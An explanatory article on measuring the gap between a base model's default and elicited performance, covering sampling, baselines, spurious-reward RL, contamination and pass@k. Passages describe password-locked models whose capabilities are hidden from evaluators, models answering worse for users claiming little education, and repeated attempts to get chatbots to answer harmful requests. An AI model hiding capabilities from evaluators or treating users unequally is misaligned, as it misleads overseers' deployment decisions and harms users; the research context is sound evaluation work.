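# Measuring the gap between what a base model usually writes and what it can be made to do

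## What is the gap between what a base model usually writes and what it can do?

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to each possible next word. A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text, not yet to follow instructions or solve tasks. It often answers a problem worse than it could. A differently worded prompt, repeated attempts or a little further training may produce a correct answer where the first attempt failed. Such methods are called elicitation, and the gap is the difference between the model's scores with and without it.

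### How a base model produces text

A base model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Its example model, with a vocabulary cut down to four words, gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

Pretraining sets these numbers. The training procedure runs through billions of tokens, most of them from the web, and at each position compares the model's distribution with the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

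loss = −log p(next token | all preceding tokens)

If the real text continues with "all", the loss is −log 0.44, about 0.82, and if it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. The formula doesn't account for truth or quality, so a wrong answer that somebody posted is as good a target as a right one.

A program writes text by sampling, which means it picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. So a base model has a distribution over continuations of a question rather than a single answer, and each output is one draw from that distribution. If a correct solution has a probability of one in fifty, someone who samples once will probably miss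 it.

A setting called temperature reshapes the distribution. The network first computes a raw score u for each token, and the sampling program divides every score by the temperature τ before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 the probability reaches 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. The words' ranking by probability never changes, and the model learns nothing new, but its score can still change a lot. If "the" were the right word, for example, its probability would fall from about a third at temperature 1 to about a twentieth at 0.1. In the limit of zero temperature, the program always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so a second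 attempt at the same prompt repeats the first.

### Training after pretraining

Post-training is everything developers do to a model's weights after pretraining. It usually includes training on human preferences between pairs of responses, but three other procedures matter more for the gap.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on instructions paired with suitable responses, often tens of thousands of pairs, and computes the loss only on the response tokens. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for it with an early GPT model. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a defensible prediction, since sentences like that do appear in lists of exercises, but it is useless as an answer.

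Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known numerical result or a unit test for code, accepts or rejects each one. Training then adjusts the weights to make the attempts that passed more likely. An answer the model never samples can't earn a reward, so people have argued since 2025 about whether RLVR adds ability or only makes existing successes more frequent.

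Distillation trains a model on answers that a stronger model wrote. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Deepseek-7B-Coder, a small coding model, on solutions from OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4. The training procedure is the same as in SFT, but the answers may contain knowledge or methods that the smaller model lacked, so a higher score afterwards is weak evidence about what the smaller model could do before.

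### Why a good predictor can write below its ability

Suppose someone gives a base model only a hard mathematics question, which asks for the largest constant for which a certain inequality holds. On the web, a bare question like this often opens a forum thread, so the model continues it as one. The first reply asks what the poster has tried, the second suggests a standard inequality but breaks off halfway, and the third offers a value derived with a sign error. This is a good prediction of how such a thread would go. A full and correct solution also has some probability, because people occasionally post one, but that probability is low. If the same question appeared under the heading of a published book of solutions, forum replies would be much less likely.

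OpenAI's researchers measured something close to this gap in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They studied Codex, a GPT model with further next-token training on public code. They wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 programming problems, then tested Codex on 158 problems, each preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or none. Codex wrote worse code after buggy code than after correct code, and the difference grew with model size. An explicit instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped a little but did not eliminate the difference.

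The researchers also raised a less interesting explanation, that buggy prompts might be so unusual that the model cannot write good code after them. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because public code is full of off-by-one errors and mistyped characters like those they had planted. That seems right, though it is an argument from the training data and not a separate test. The gap's growth with model size also fits the prediction account, because a larger model is better at both continuing good code and detecting signs of a careless programmer.

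*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) illustrates the gap with the example of an actress. If she knows a person well enough to predict their mistakes, she can play that person, mistakes included, without being as error-prone herself. The quality of a performance therefore may not reflect the performer's ability. The analogy doesn't show how large this gap is in any particular model.

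Sampling adds a second source of bad output. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, relaying an argument of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, describes a chatbot that is annotating a chess game and writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Every later token is conditioned on that false sentence, and the analysis becomes nonsense. Other commenters replied that a writer can notice a mistake and go back, and that a model might do so too. Still, one unlucky token early in an answer can make a model fail a problem that it would get right in the next sample.

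### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it, which a test score does not separate. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. In their example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that casts the model as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, since a model could then succeed by looking words up.

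Many prompts fall between drawing out an ability the model already has and supplying one it lacks. Worked examples are the most common of these, and some evidence suggests that they mostly draw out existing ability. Jurafsky and Martin note that demonstrations with incorrect answers can still improve results, so much of the benefit must come from conveying the task and the format. The correct solutions shown to the model in the Codex test were also for problems other than the one it had to solve.

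Under this definition, it is much easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. A single prompt that elicits the capability is enough to show the model has it, but even after a hundred prompts fail, another might work. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from an evaluator if such a prompt exists but the evaluator doesn't know it. To test elicitation methods, they built models with capabilities hidden behind a password.

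Their definition covers what someone could get from a model by prompting it, but not what someone with the weights could get by fine-tuning it a little. The earlier *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* also counts a model as capable of a task if fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used can make it do the task. The fine-tuning must draw out abilities already latent in the model and add nothing new. The weakness of this condition is that it requires a way to tell latent abilities from new ones, which much of the later research tries to find.

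*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a third definition, which is stricter in another way. It counts a capability as present only if the model's *average* performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. A model that succeeds under one reasonable prompt in twenty might have the capability by Greenblatt's standard but not by this one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* would then call the capability latent, meaning that prompting or steering can bring it out without training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead requires a minimum probability of success within a computing budget, partly to exclude lucky guesses.

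### The gap as a number

With the definitions this unsettled, it is safer to define the gap by procedure. Fix a model, a set of problems and a way of marking answers. Then:

gap = score under a stated elicitation method and budget − default score

The budget covers whatever the method uses, such as attempts, tokens or training examples. Measuring the gap also requires stating the default, which is usually one attempt with a plain prompt and a fixed temperature.

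The inequality question is an example of how much the score can change. If 2 in 100 continuations of the bare question contain the right constant, the default score is 2%.

- The solutions-book prompt raises the chance to 20%. The gap is 18 points.
- With the bare prompt and 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is about 87%. The gap is 85 points, if somebody can recognise the right one.
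- With the same 100 attempts and a random choice among them, the score is 2% again and the gap is zero.
- If the program submits the most common value instead, it will probably submit the forum's favourite mistake. The score drops to almost nothing, and the gap is slightly negative.
- Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions might give 60%, a gap of 58 points, some unknown part of which the training supplied.

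It is the same base model on every line.

Real measurements vary in the same way. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares the share of questions a model gets right in their original wording, under at least one paraphrase, and under every paraphrase. On TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark, the share right under at least one paraphrase was well above accuracy on the original wording. Guessing can produce part of that difference without any hidden knowledge. Someone who guesses separately on each of five paraphrases of a four-option question would be right at least once about 76% of the time.

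A model's measured ability also depends on what information the method gives it about the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a way of drawing out abilities without human labels, and includes a case designed to make it fail. In each pair of poems, only one mentioned the sun, and that one was counted as better. Llama 70B was asked only which poem was better, and the method did no better than chance. The model could presumably spot the word "sun", but nothing had indicated that the word mattered. The paper also includes a task on which pretrained models far outperform people. On that task, prompts with labels from human annotators fell short of the models' full capability, and so did commercial post-training. Examples from people who are worse at the task than the model can lower its score.

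Which elicitation methods should count depends on what the measurement is for. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists methods including better prompts, choosing the best of several responses, access to a command line or the internet, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. AISI cites research that found elicitation improves performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute. An institute that wants to know what a malicious user could achieve has good reason to include internet access. Someone asking what pretraining alone put into the weights should exclude it, because the model could look up information it didn't learn in pretraining.

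### Why anyone measures it

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to a test of whether someone understands that another person holds a false belief. A child may fail because the wording confused her, and a base model may fail because it can't reply in the required format, even though it assigns the right completion a higher probability than the wrong ones.

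A mistake of this kind matters in safety work because developers decide whether to release a model partly on tests of dangerous capabilities, for instance in biology or hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that if evaluators fail to elicit such a capability, the developer may make a catastrophic decision to deploy the model. The evaluators' own prompts can cause this failure. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

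The gap also matters to the debate over whether a model trained on human text can become more able than the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that human authorship alone doesn't limit what the training rewards, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two primes and post the product followed by its factors, but to predict the factors from the product, a model would have to factorise it. Critics replied that you can't infer much about what a network of realistic size will learn from what its loss function rewards, and one saw no reason to expect such models ever to predict that well. Both points can be true. How able a given base model becomes is an empirical question, and its typical forum-style reply is poor evidence, because a model that could solve the problem might well write the same reply.

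## How is a base model's ordinary performance measured?

The gap is the difference between two scores, so any error in the default score changes the gap by the same amount. Researchers have published default scores between 0% and 69% for a single base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same test, MATH-500. The test has 500 competition questions with short answers that a program can check. The model has 7 billion parameters and was made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and much of the 2025 research on RLVR started from it.

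### Prompts and templates

A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds solved examples before the question. A chat template wraps the question in fixed text, such as a marker that opens the user's turn. Developers use templates to train chat models, so there is little reason to expect a pure base model to respond well to one.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the MATH-500 problems in four prompt formats, with greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens. The model scored 69.0% with the question alone, 61.6% with four solved examples, and 50.6% in the template of Qwen's own chat models. It scored 0.0% in the template of DeepSeek-R1, which describes an assistant that thinks before it answers. Over five benchmarks, the model averaged 38.2% with the question alone and 23.8% with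 the four examples.

We would expect the reverse from a model that continues a bare question as a forum thread. Liu and colleagues point out that Alibaba used question-and-answer pairs from chat models in pretraining, and they suspect the model learned them as continuous text. Llama and DeepSeek base models behaved more as expected, answering questions more often when they had a suitable template. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer without one.

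Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried five prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*. The best-performing prompt was a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, although they note that randomly picked text doesn't always help. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the same model in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, using a standardised evaluation with settings tuned for each model.

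| Set-up for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any RL | MATH-500 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 template | 0.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen's default prompt | 49.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Qwen template, greedy decoding | 50.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | Shao and colleagues |
| Four solved examples | 61.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Standardised evaluation, mean of three runs | 64.3% | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
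| Placeholder text before the question | 68.8% | Shao and colleagues |
| Question alone, greedy decoding | 69.0% | Liu and colleagues |

No single row is clearly the model's ordinary performance. The 0.0% mostly reflects a mismatch between model and template, while picking the best of eight set-ups is already a form of elicitation. The choice of set-up matters most when researchers train a model in a template that doesn't suit it and test it in that template before and after. Liu and colleagues found that a mismatched template can destroy a model's reasoning ability, which RL then rebuilds. Some of the measured gain is therefore recovery of ability that the model had before the template disrupted it.

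### Decoding, output limits and answer extraction

Greedy decoding and random sampling can give quite different scores on a small test. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, a competition exam with 30 problems. Greedy decoding solved five of them (16.7%), while sampling at temperature 0.6 averaged 10.0% over eight runs. Another batch of samples at the same temperature averaged 12.5%. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the two methods differed by less than a point.

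Much of this is chance. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score has a standard deviation of about 8 points from one run to the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computing cluster moved its AIME score by up to 8 points. Those models were all post-trained, but a 30-problem test is just as noisy for a base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

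The output limit affects the score because a solution cut off before the answer scores zero. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 RL-trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from how often a model finished in time. Yang then selected problems on which the RL model did better at 4,000 tokens. On new samples, the RL model scored 0.68 and the starting model 0.44, but with 64,000 tokens the starting model reached 0.80. On problems selected at 8,000 tokens, the starting model closed most of the gap but not all of it. Finishing sooner saves money on tokens, but it isn't evidence of new mathematical ability.

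All 20 starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning. A tight limit can have the opposite effect on a model that starts out answering briefly. Yang also examined one such model. RL training lengthened its answers, and the share it finished within 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to 65%, so a tight limit would understate its gain.

Finally, a program has to find the answer in the text, usually by looking for a LaTeX box. With Qwen's default prompt, Shao and colleagues' program could extract an answer from only 78.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses. The model's official score was 49.4%, but if every response without an extractable answer counted as wrong, the model was right in about 63% of the others. Format can't explain all the differences between prompts, because the "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer extractable answers (72.1%) but a higher score.

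### Gains over weak baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores reported in seven popular papers on RL for language models with official or standardised figures. In most of the papers, the reported score was much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than its starting model did when the starting model was properly evaluated. They argue that better prompts and sampling settings could have produced the reported gains without any training.

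*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% before training and about 71% after training with random rewards, a gain of 21.4 points. The gain is 6.5 points if the starting score is Hochlehnert and colleagues' 64.3%, and less than 2 if it is the model's score when prompted with the bare question. Training with correct rewards reached 78.5%, well above every score in the table.

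Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models, so a better evaluation might raise those models' scores too. They concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model's zero-shot score with a few-shot baseline, but argue that a method that claims to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting alone. That minimum standard seems right to me.

When Hochlehnert and colleagues reran three RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the models scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, which was 12 to 15 points above a fairly measured baseline. The same versions beat the starting model by 2 to 10 points on AIME 2024, but none was clearly better on AIME 2025. Some trained models also scored lower in the rerun than first reported. Liu and colleagues had reported 43.3% on AIME 2024 for their RL-trained model, Oat-Zero-7B, with greedy decoding, while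 Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.0% over ten runs.

### Training with random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues wanted to know how little information a reward could carry and still improve a model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and kept everything else constant.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
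| An answer known to be wrong, but common among the model's attempts | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

They repeated the experiment on eight more models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards, including the one for wrong answers. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse unless the reward was informative.

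Shao and colleagues' main explanation is a habit they call code reasoning. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python code, whose output the model predicted without running it. The model was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share with code to 90% or more. A prompt can have much the same effect as this training. When the researchers made every response begin "Let's solve this using Python", the score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model had no useful coding habit to bring out.

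Code explains only part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still raised scores on MATH-500.

It is also odd that a coin flip can push a model in any direction at all. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer *i* an advantage:

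Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With random rewards, every answer has an average advantage of zero. Even if most of the model's answers are right, random rewards don't favour right answers, because most of the penalised answers are right too.

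Shao and colleagues attribute the push to clipping, a rule that stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability exceeds 1 + ε times its old value. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to write. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO came to favour the action that was more likely at the start, while a simpler algorithm did not.

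Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to be a useful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

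Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that a model's response to training with random rewards depends on something in the model itself, as well as on the quality of its sampled answers. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding curated, task-focused data. They trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. On answers written by the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Luck also had a large effect on individual runs, since the best of the later checkpoint's runs went from 13.5% to 80%, far more than the average gain.

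### Contamination

A simpler explanation for Qwen's gains is that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, could reproduce the rest more than half the time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, puts the rates at 54.6% for Qwen and 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 63.8% of the questions correctly when given only the first 80% of each. Those correct answers are weaker evidence, because the missing part of a question is sometimes guessable, but it is hard to see how a model could reproduce so many exact endings without having seen them.

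On a clean set of newly generated calculations, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, the weak and spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further, hypothesizing that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

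Contamination probably explains a good part of the Qwen results on old benchmarks, but not the whole effect. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it couldn't have done by recalling stored answers. Mao and colleagues got gains from random rewards on synthetic problems that no model could have memorised. Chen and colleagues' results on Llama are less decisive, because they come mainly from MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting conclusions in this field to how well a model already fits the task.

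### Training on the test task

A model can have an unfair advantage on a test without having seen any of the questions. If its developers included thousands of similar exercises in pretraining, it will know the format and the usual methods, and it will score higher than an equally capable model without that practice. In 2024 Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed correcting for this by giving every model the same small amount of training on the task before comparing them.

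*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that a follow-up study found this gives a more consistent measure of performance. The paper also describes some problems. For reasoning tasks, the result depends heavily on which training set the evaluator picks. Some benchmarks come with unsuitable training data. MMLU, for example, tests general knowledge, but its training data is mostly reading comprehension. In fields such as clinical medicine, experts would have to write the examples at great cost. The paper proposes an RL method that needs no training set. It would be worth checking that such a method affects all models similarly, since Shao and colleagues found that two RL methods with very little supervision helped Qwen models and often did nothing for others.

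Equal default scores can mislead. Two of Mao and colleagues' checkpoints scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic, but after the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. However, if a checkpoint has already been trained on the task, its score is an elicited score and can't also serve as the default when measuring the gap.

### Base models and starting models

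Many papers call the checkpoint where they start RL the "base model", even if it has already had a lot of post-training. All 20 of Yang's pairs start from models that already reason at length. A popular choice is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the outputs of its much stronger R1 model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues reported MATH-500 scores of 51.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 84.9% for the distilled model, and 87.8% for DeepScaleR, an RL-trained version of the distilled model. Distillation accounts for 33 of the 36 points between the first and the last, and RL for 3, though some of the 33 may be due to the true base model's much shorter output limit. Most other RL-trained versions of the distilled model showed no significant improvement over it. A study that starts from the distilled model can measure what RL added, but not what the model had learned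 from pretraining alone.

Even an official base model may have been trained on more than ordinary text. Qwen2.5-Math had chat data in its pretraining, and OLMo-2 had a late training phase on task-focused data. An easy way to detect this is Liu and colleagues' test, which checks whether a model answers a bare question or merely continues it.

### What a trustworthy baseline reports

Zhang and colleagues come close to a complete statement of a baseline. They give one prompt to every model, state the temperature, token limit and marking program, and removed AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from their training data. Taking the problems above together, a baseline should report:

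- the exact checkpoint, and all the training it had before the experiment
- the full prompt, including any template, system message and solved examples, with scores under a few reasonable alternatives
- the decoding settings, the number of runs and the spread between them
- the output limit, and the share of answers that hit it
- the rule for extracting answers, and the share of responses in which it found none
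- whether the test is newer than the model, or what check for contamination was made
- the trained model's score under the same conditions, with the raw outputs of both models

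## What do many attempts at the same problem reveal?

A baseline measures how often a single attempt succeeds, but a model that fails a problem once may solve it on the tenth try or the thousandth. The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Many papers call pass@k "coverage", meaning the share of problems that the model solves at least once within a stated number of attempts.

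### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. They could draw k answers and note whether any is correct, but that gives a single yes or no per problem, and the result varies a lot from run to run. OpenAI's researchers proposed a steadier method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They drew n answers per problem (200, for values of k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and computed:

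estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n answers, and C(n − c, k) of those picks contain only wrong answers, so the ratio is the share of picks that fail. Each pick amounts to k independent draws from the model, so it fails with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of failing picks therefore has expected value (1 − p)^k, which makes the estimate correct on average for any p.

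Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick five answers, and 56 of them miss both correct ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The shortcut of putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives a lower figure, 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67.

The shortcut is too low on average. If the true rate is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.67, and the shortcut is exactly right for this batch. But other batches of ten can contain zero, one, or four correct answers. Over all possible batches, the shortcut averages 0.59, while the estimator averages 0.67. The curve flattens as p rises, so an unlucky batch lowers the shortcut more than a lucky batch raises it.

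The estimator needs at least k independent attempts at every problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a misuse in which people take n to be the number of test cases run on one program, which doesn't measure what a second attempt would produce. The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because varied answers help when only one has to be right. A pass@100 measured at the best temperature for pass@1 will therefore be too low.

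### How coverage grows with the number of attempts

The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the programming problems in OpenAI's HumanEval test with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. On one problem, it had a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, which gives a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts.

AlphaCode, an earlier system for competitive programming, kept improving with up to a million samples per problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied this improvement systematically in *Large Language Monkeys*, across many models and several kinds of task. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming, and up to 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from GitHub software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of these issues with one attempt and 56%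 with 250, while the best published single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts with this model also fixed more issues than one attempt with GPT-4o, at less than a third of the price.

Repeated attempts helped base models as well as post-trained models such as DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. Pythia-160M, a tiny base model, solved 0.27% of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. But no Pythia model solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

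Brown and colleagues found that many of these curves roughly follow log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b, with a and b fitted to each model and test, so the shortfall from full coverage shrinks as a power of k once coverage is high. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this is odd, because the failure rate on any single problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

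The answer lies in the mix of problems. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

This is 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. For a single problem with p = 0.1, the chance that every attempt fails drops from 35% to 0.003% over the same range. After k attempts the model has probably solved most problems with p well above 1/k, so the average depends almost entirely on how many problems lie below that. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had derived a similar law by assuming that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

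Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems, using Brown's Pythia data and a separate set of attempts to make chatbots answer harmful requests. In the second set, one model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law because it answered every request within the allowed number of attempts, which left no tail of very hard cases to slow the fall in the average. A smooth coverage curve therefore reflects how hard one test's problems are for one model, and the same model can have a quite different curve on another test.

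Researchers have since studied how well a few samples predict the results of many. The usual method is to fit a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this misleads because the points on the curve come from the same samples and so aren't independent, and because a power law may hold only at values of k that the small sample never reaches. They instead fit a beta distribution to the success counts and spend more samples on the hardest problems. Their predictions were at least as good as the older methods' in every case they tried, when checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem.

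Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that an average success rate can hide large differences between problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems in 27% of attempts. With ten attempts at each problem, it solves 61% of them, compared with the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard for it, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching models helps less than one might hope, since the success rates of Llama and Google's Gemma-7B on these problems have a correlation of 0.80.

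### What zero successes prove

Researchers often want to say that a model *cannot* solve a problem. Suppose it has failed 128 times out of 128. With a true success rate p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^128, and setting that equal to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 2.3%

A run of 128 failures rules out only success rates above about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. In general, n failures in a row put an upper bound of about 3/n on the success rate. After 1,024 failures the bound is 0.3%, and after 10,000, as with Pythia on competitive programming, it is 0.03%.

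A model can fail all 128 attempts at a problem and still have a success rate large enough to matter. With a true rate of 0.5%, it would fail all 128 slightly more than half the time, yet it would have a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If someone counts that problem as unsolvable for this model and a second model then solves it, the difference may be pure luck. The risk grows with the number of problems in the test. Among 20 problems with a true rate of 2.3%, one on average will show no success in 128 attempts.

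Schaeffer and colleagues handle these problems as a group. They can't measure a success rate below 1/n, but they know how many problems had no successes, so they fit a distribution that puts the right number below 1/n. This can predict how many more problems a larger budget would solve, though not which ones. It also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero. A beta distribution gives no problem a success rate of exactly zero, so its predicted coverage always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Iyengar's method allows some problems to have a success rate of zero.

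In principle, a success rate is almost never exactly zero. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text some probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Many sampling programs cut off the least likely tokens, as OpenAI's did in the Codex tests, and this can make a particular answer impossible. Otherwise, a claim that a model can't solve a problem is meaningful only if it specifies how many samples the model is allowed.

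### Lucky guesses

Successes can also mislead, because a model can guess the right answer. Answers on the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing uniformly at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%, and at least once in 128 attempts with probability 12%.

Language models favor some guesses over others, which can help or hurt them. If rough reasoning narrows the choice to 100 plausible values, guessing among them succeeds within 128 attempts 72% of the time. But a model stuck on one wrong value may never reach the right one. A working program or a formal proof is much harder to guess.

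Guessing probably explains a good part of Pythia-160M's 57% on competition mathematics, where many answers are small whole numbers. Brown and colleagues suggest that the Pythia models scored zero on programming because they had seen little code in training. They may be right, but models that were mostly guessing would show the same pattern.

By contrast, a stronger model seems to reason soundly in most cases where it reaches the listed answer to an easier problem. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school mathematics problems in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the listed answer, and found the reasoning sound in 96 of them. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound. Three of the other four were for a problem whose listed answer was wrong. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so it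 was scored as unable to solve the problem.

### Requiring correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. The estimator is the same as before, except that c is now the number of attempts that pass both checks.

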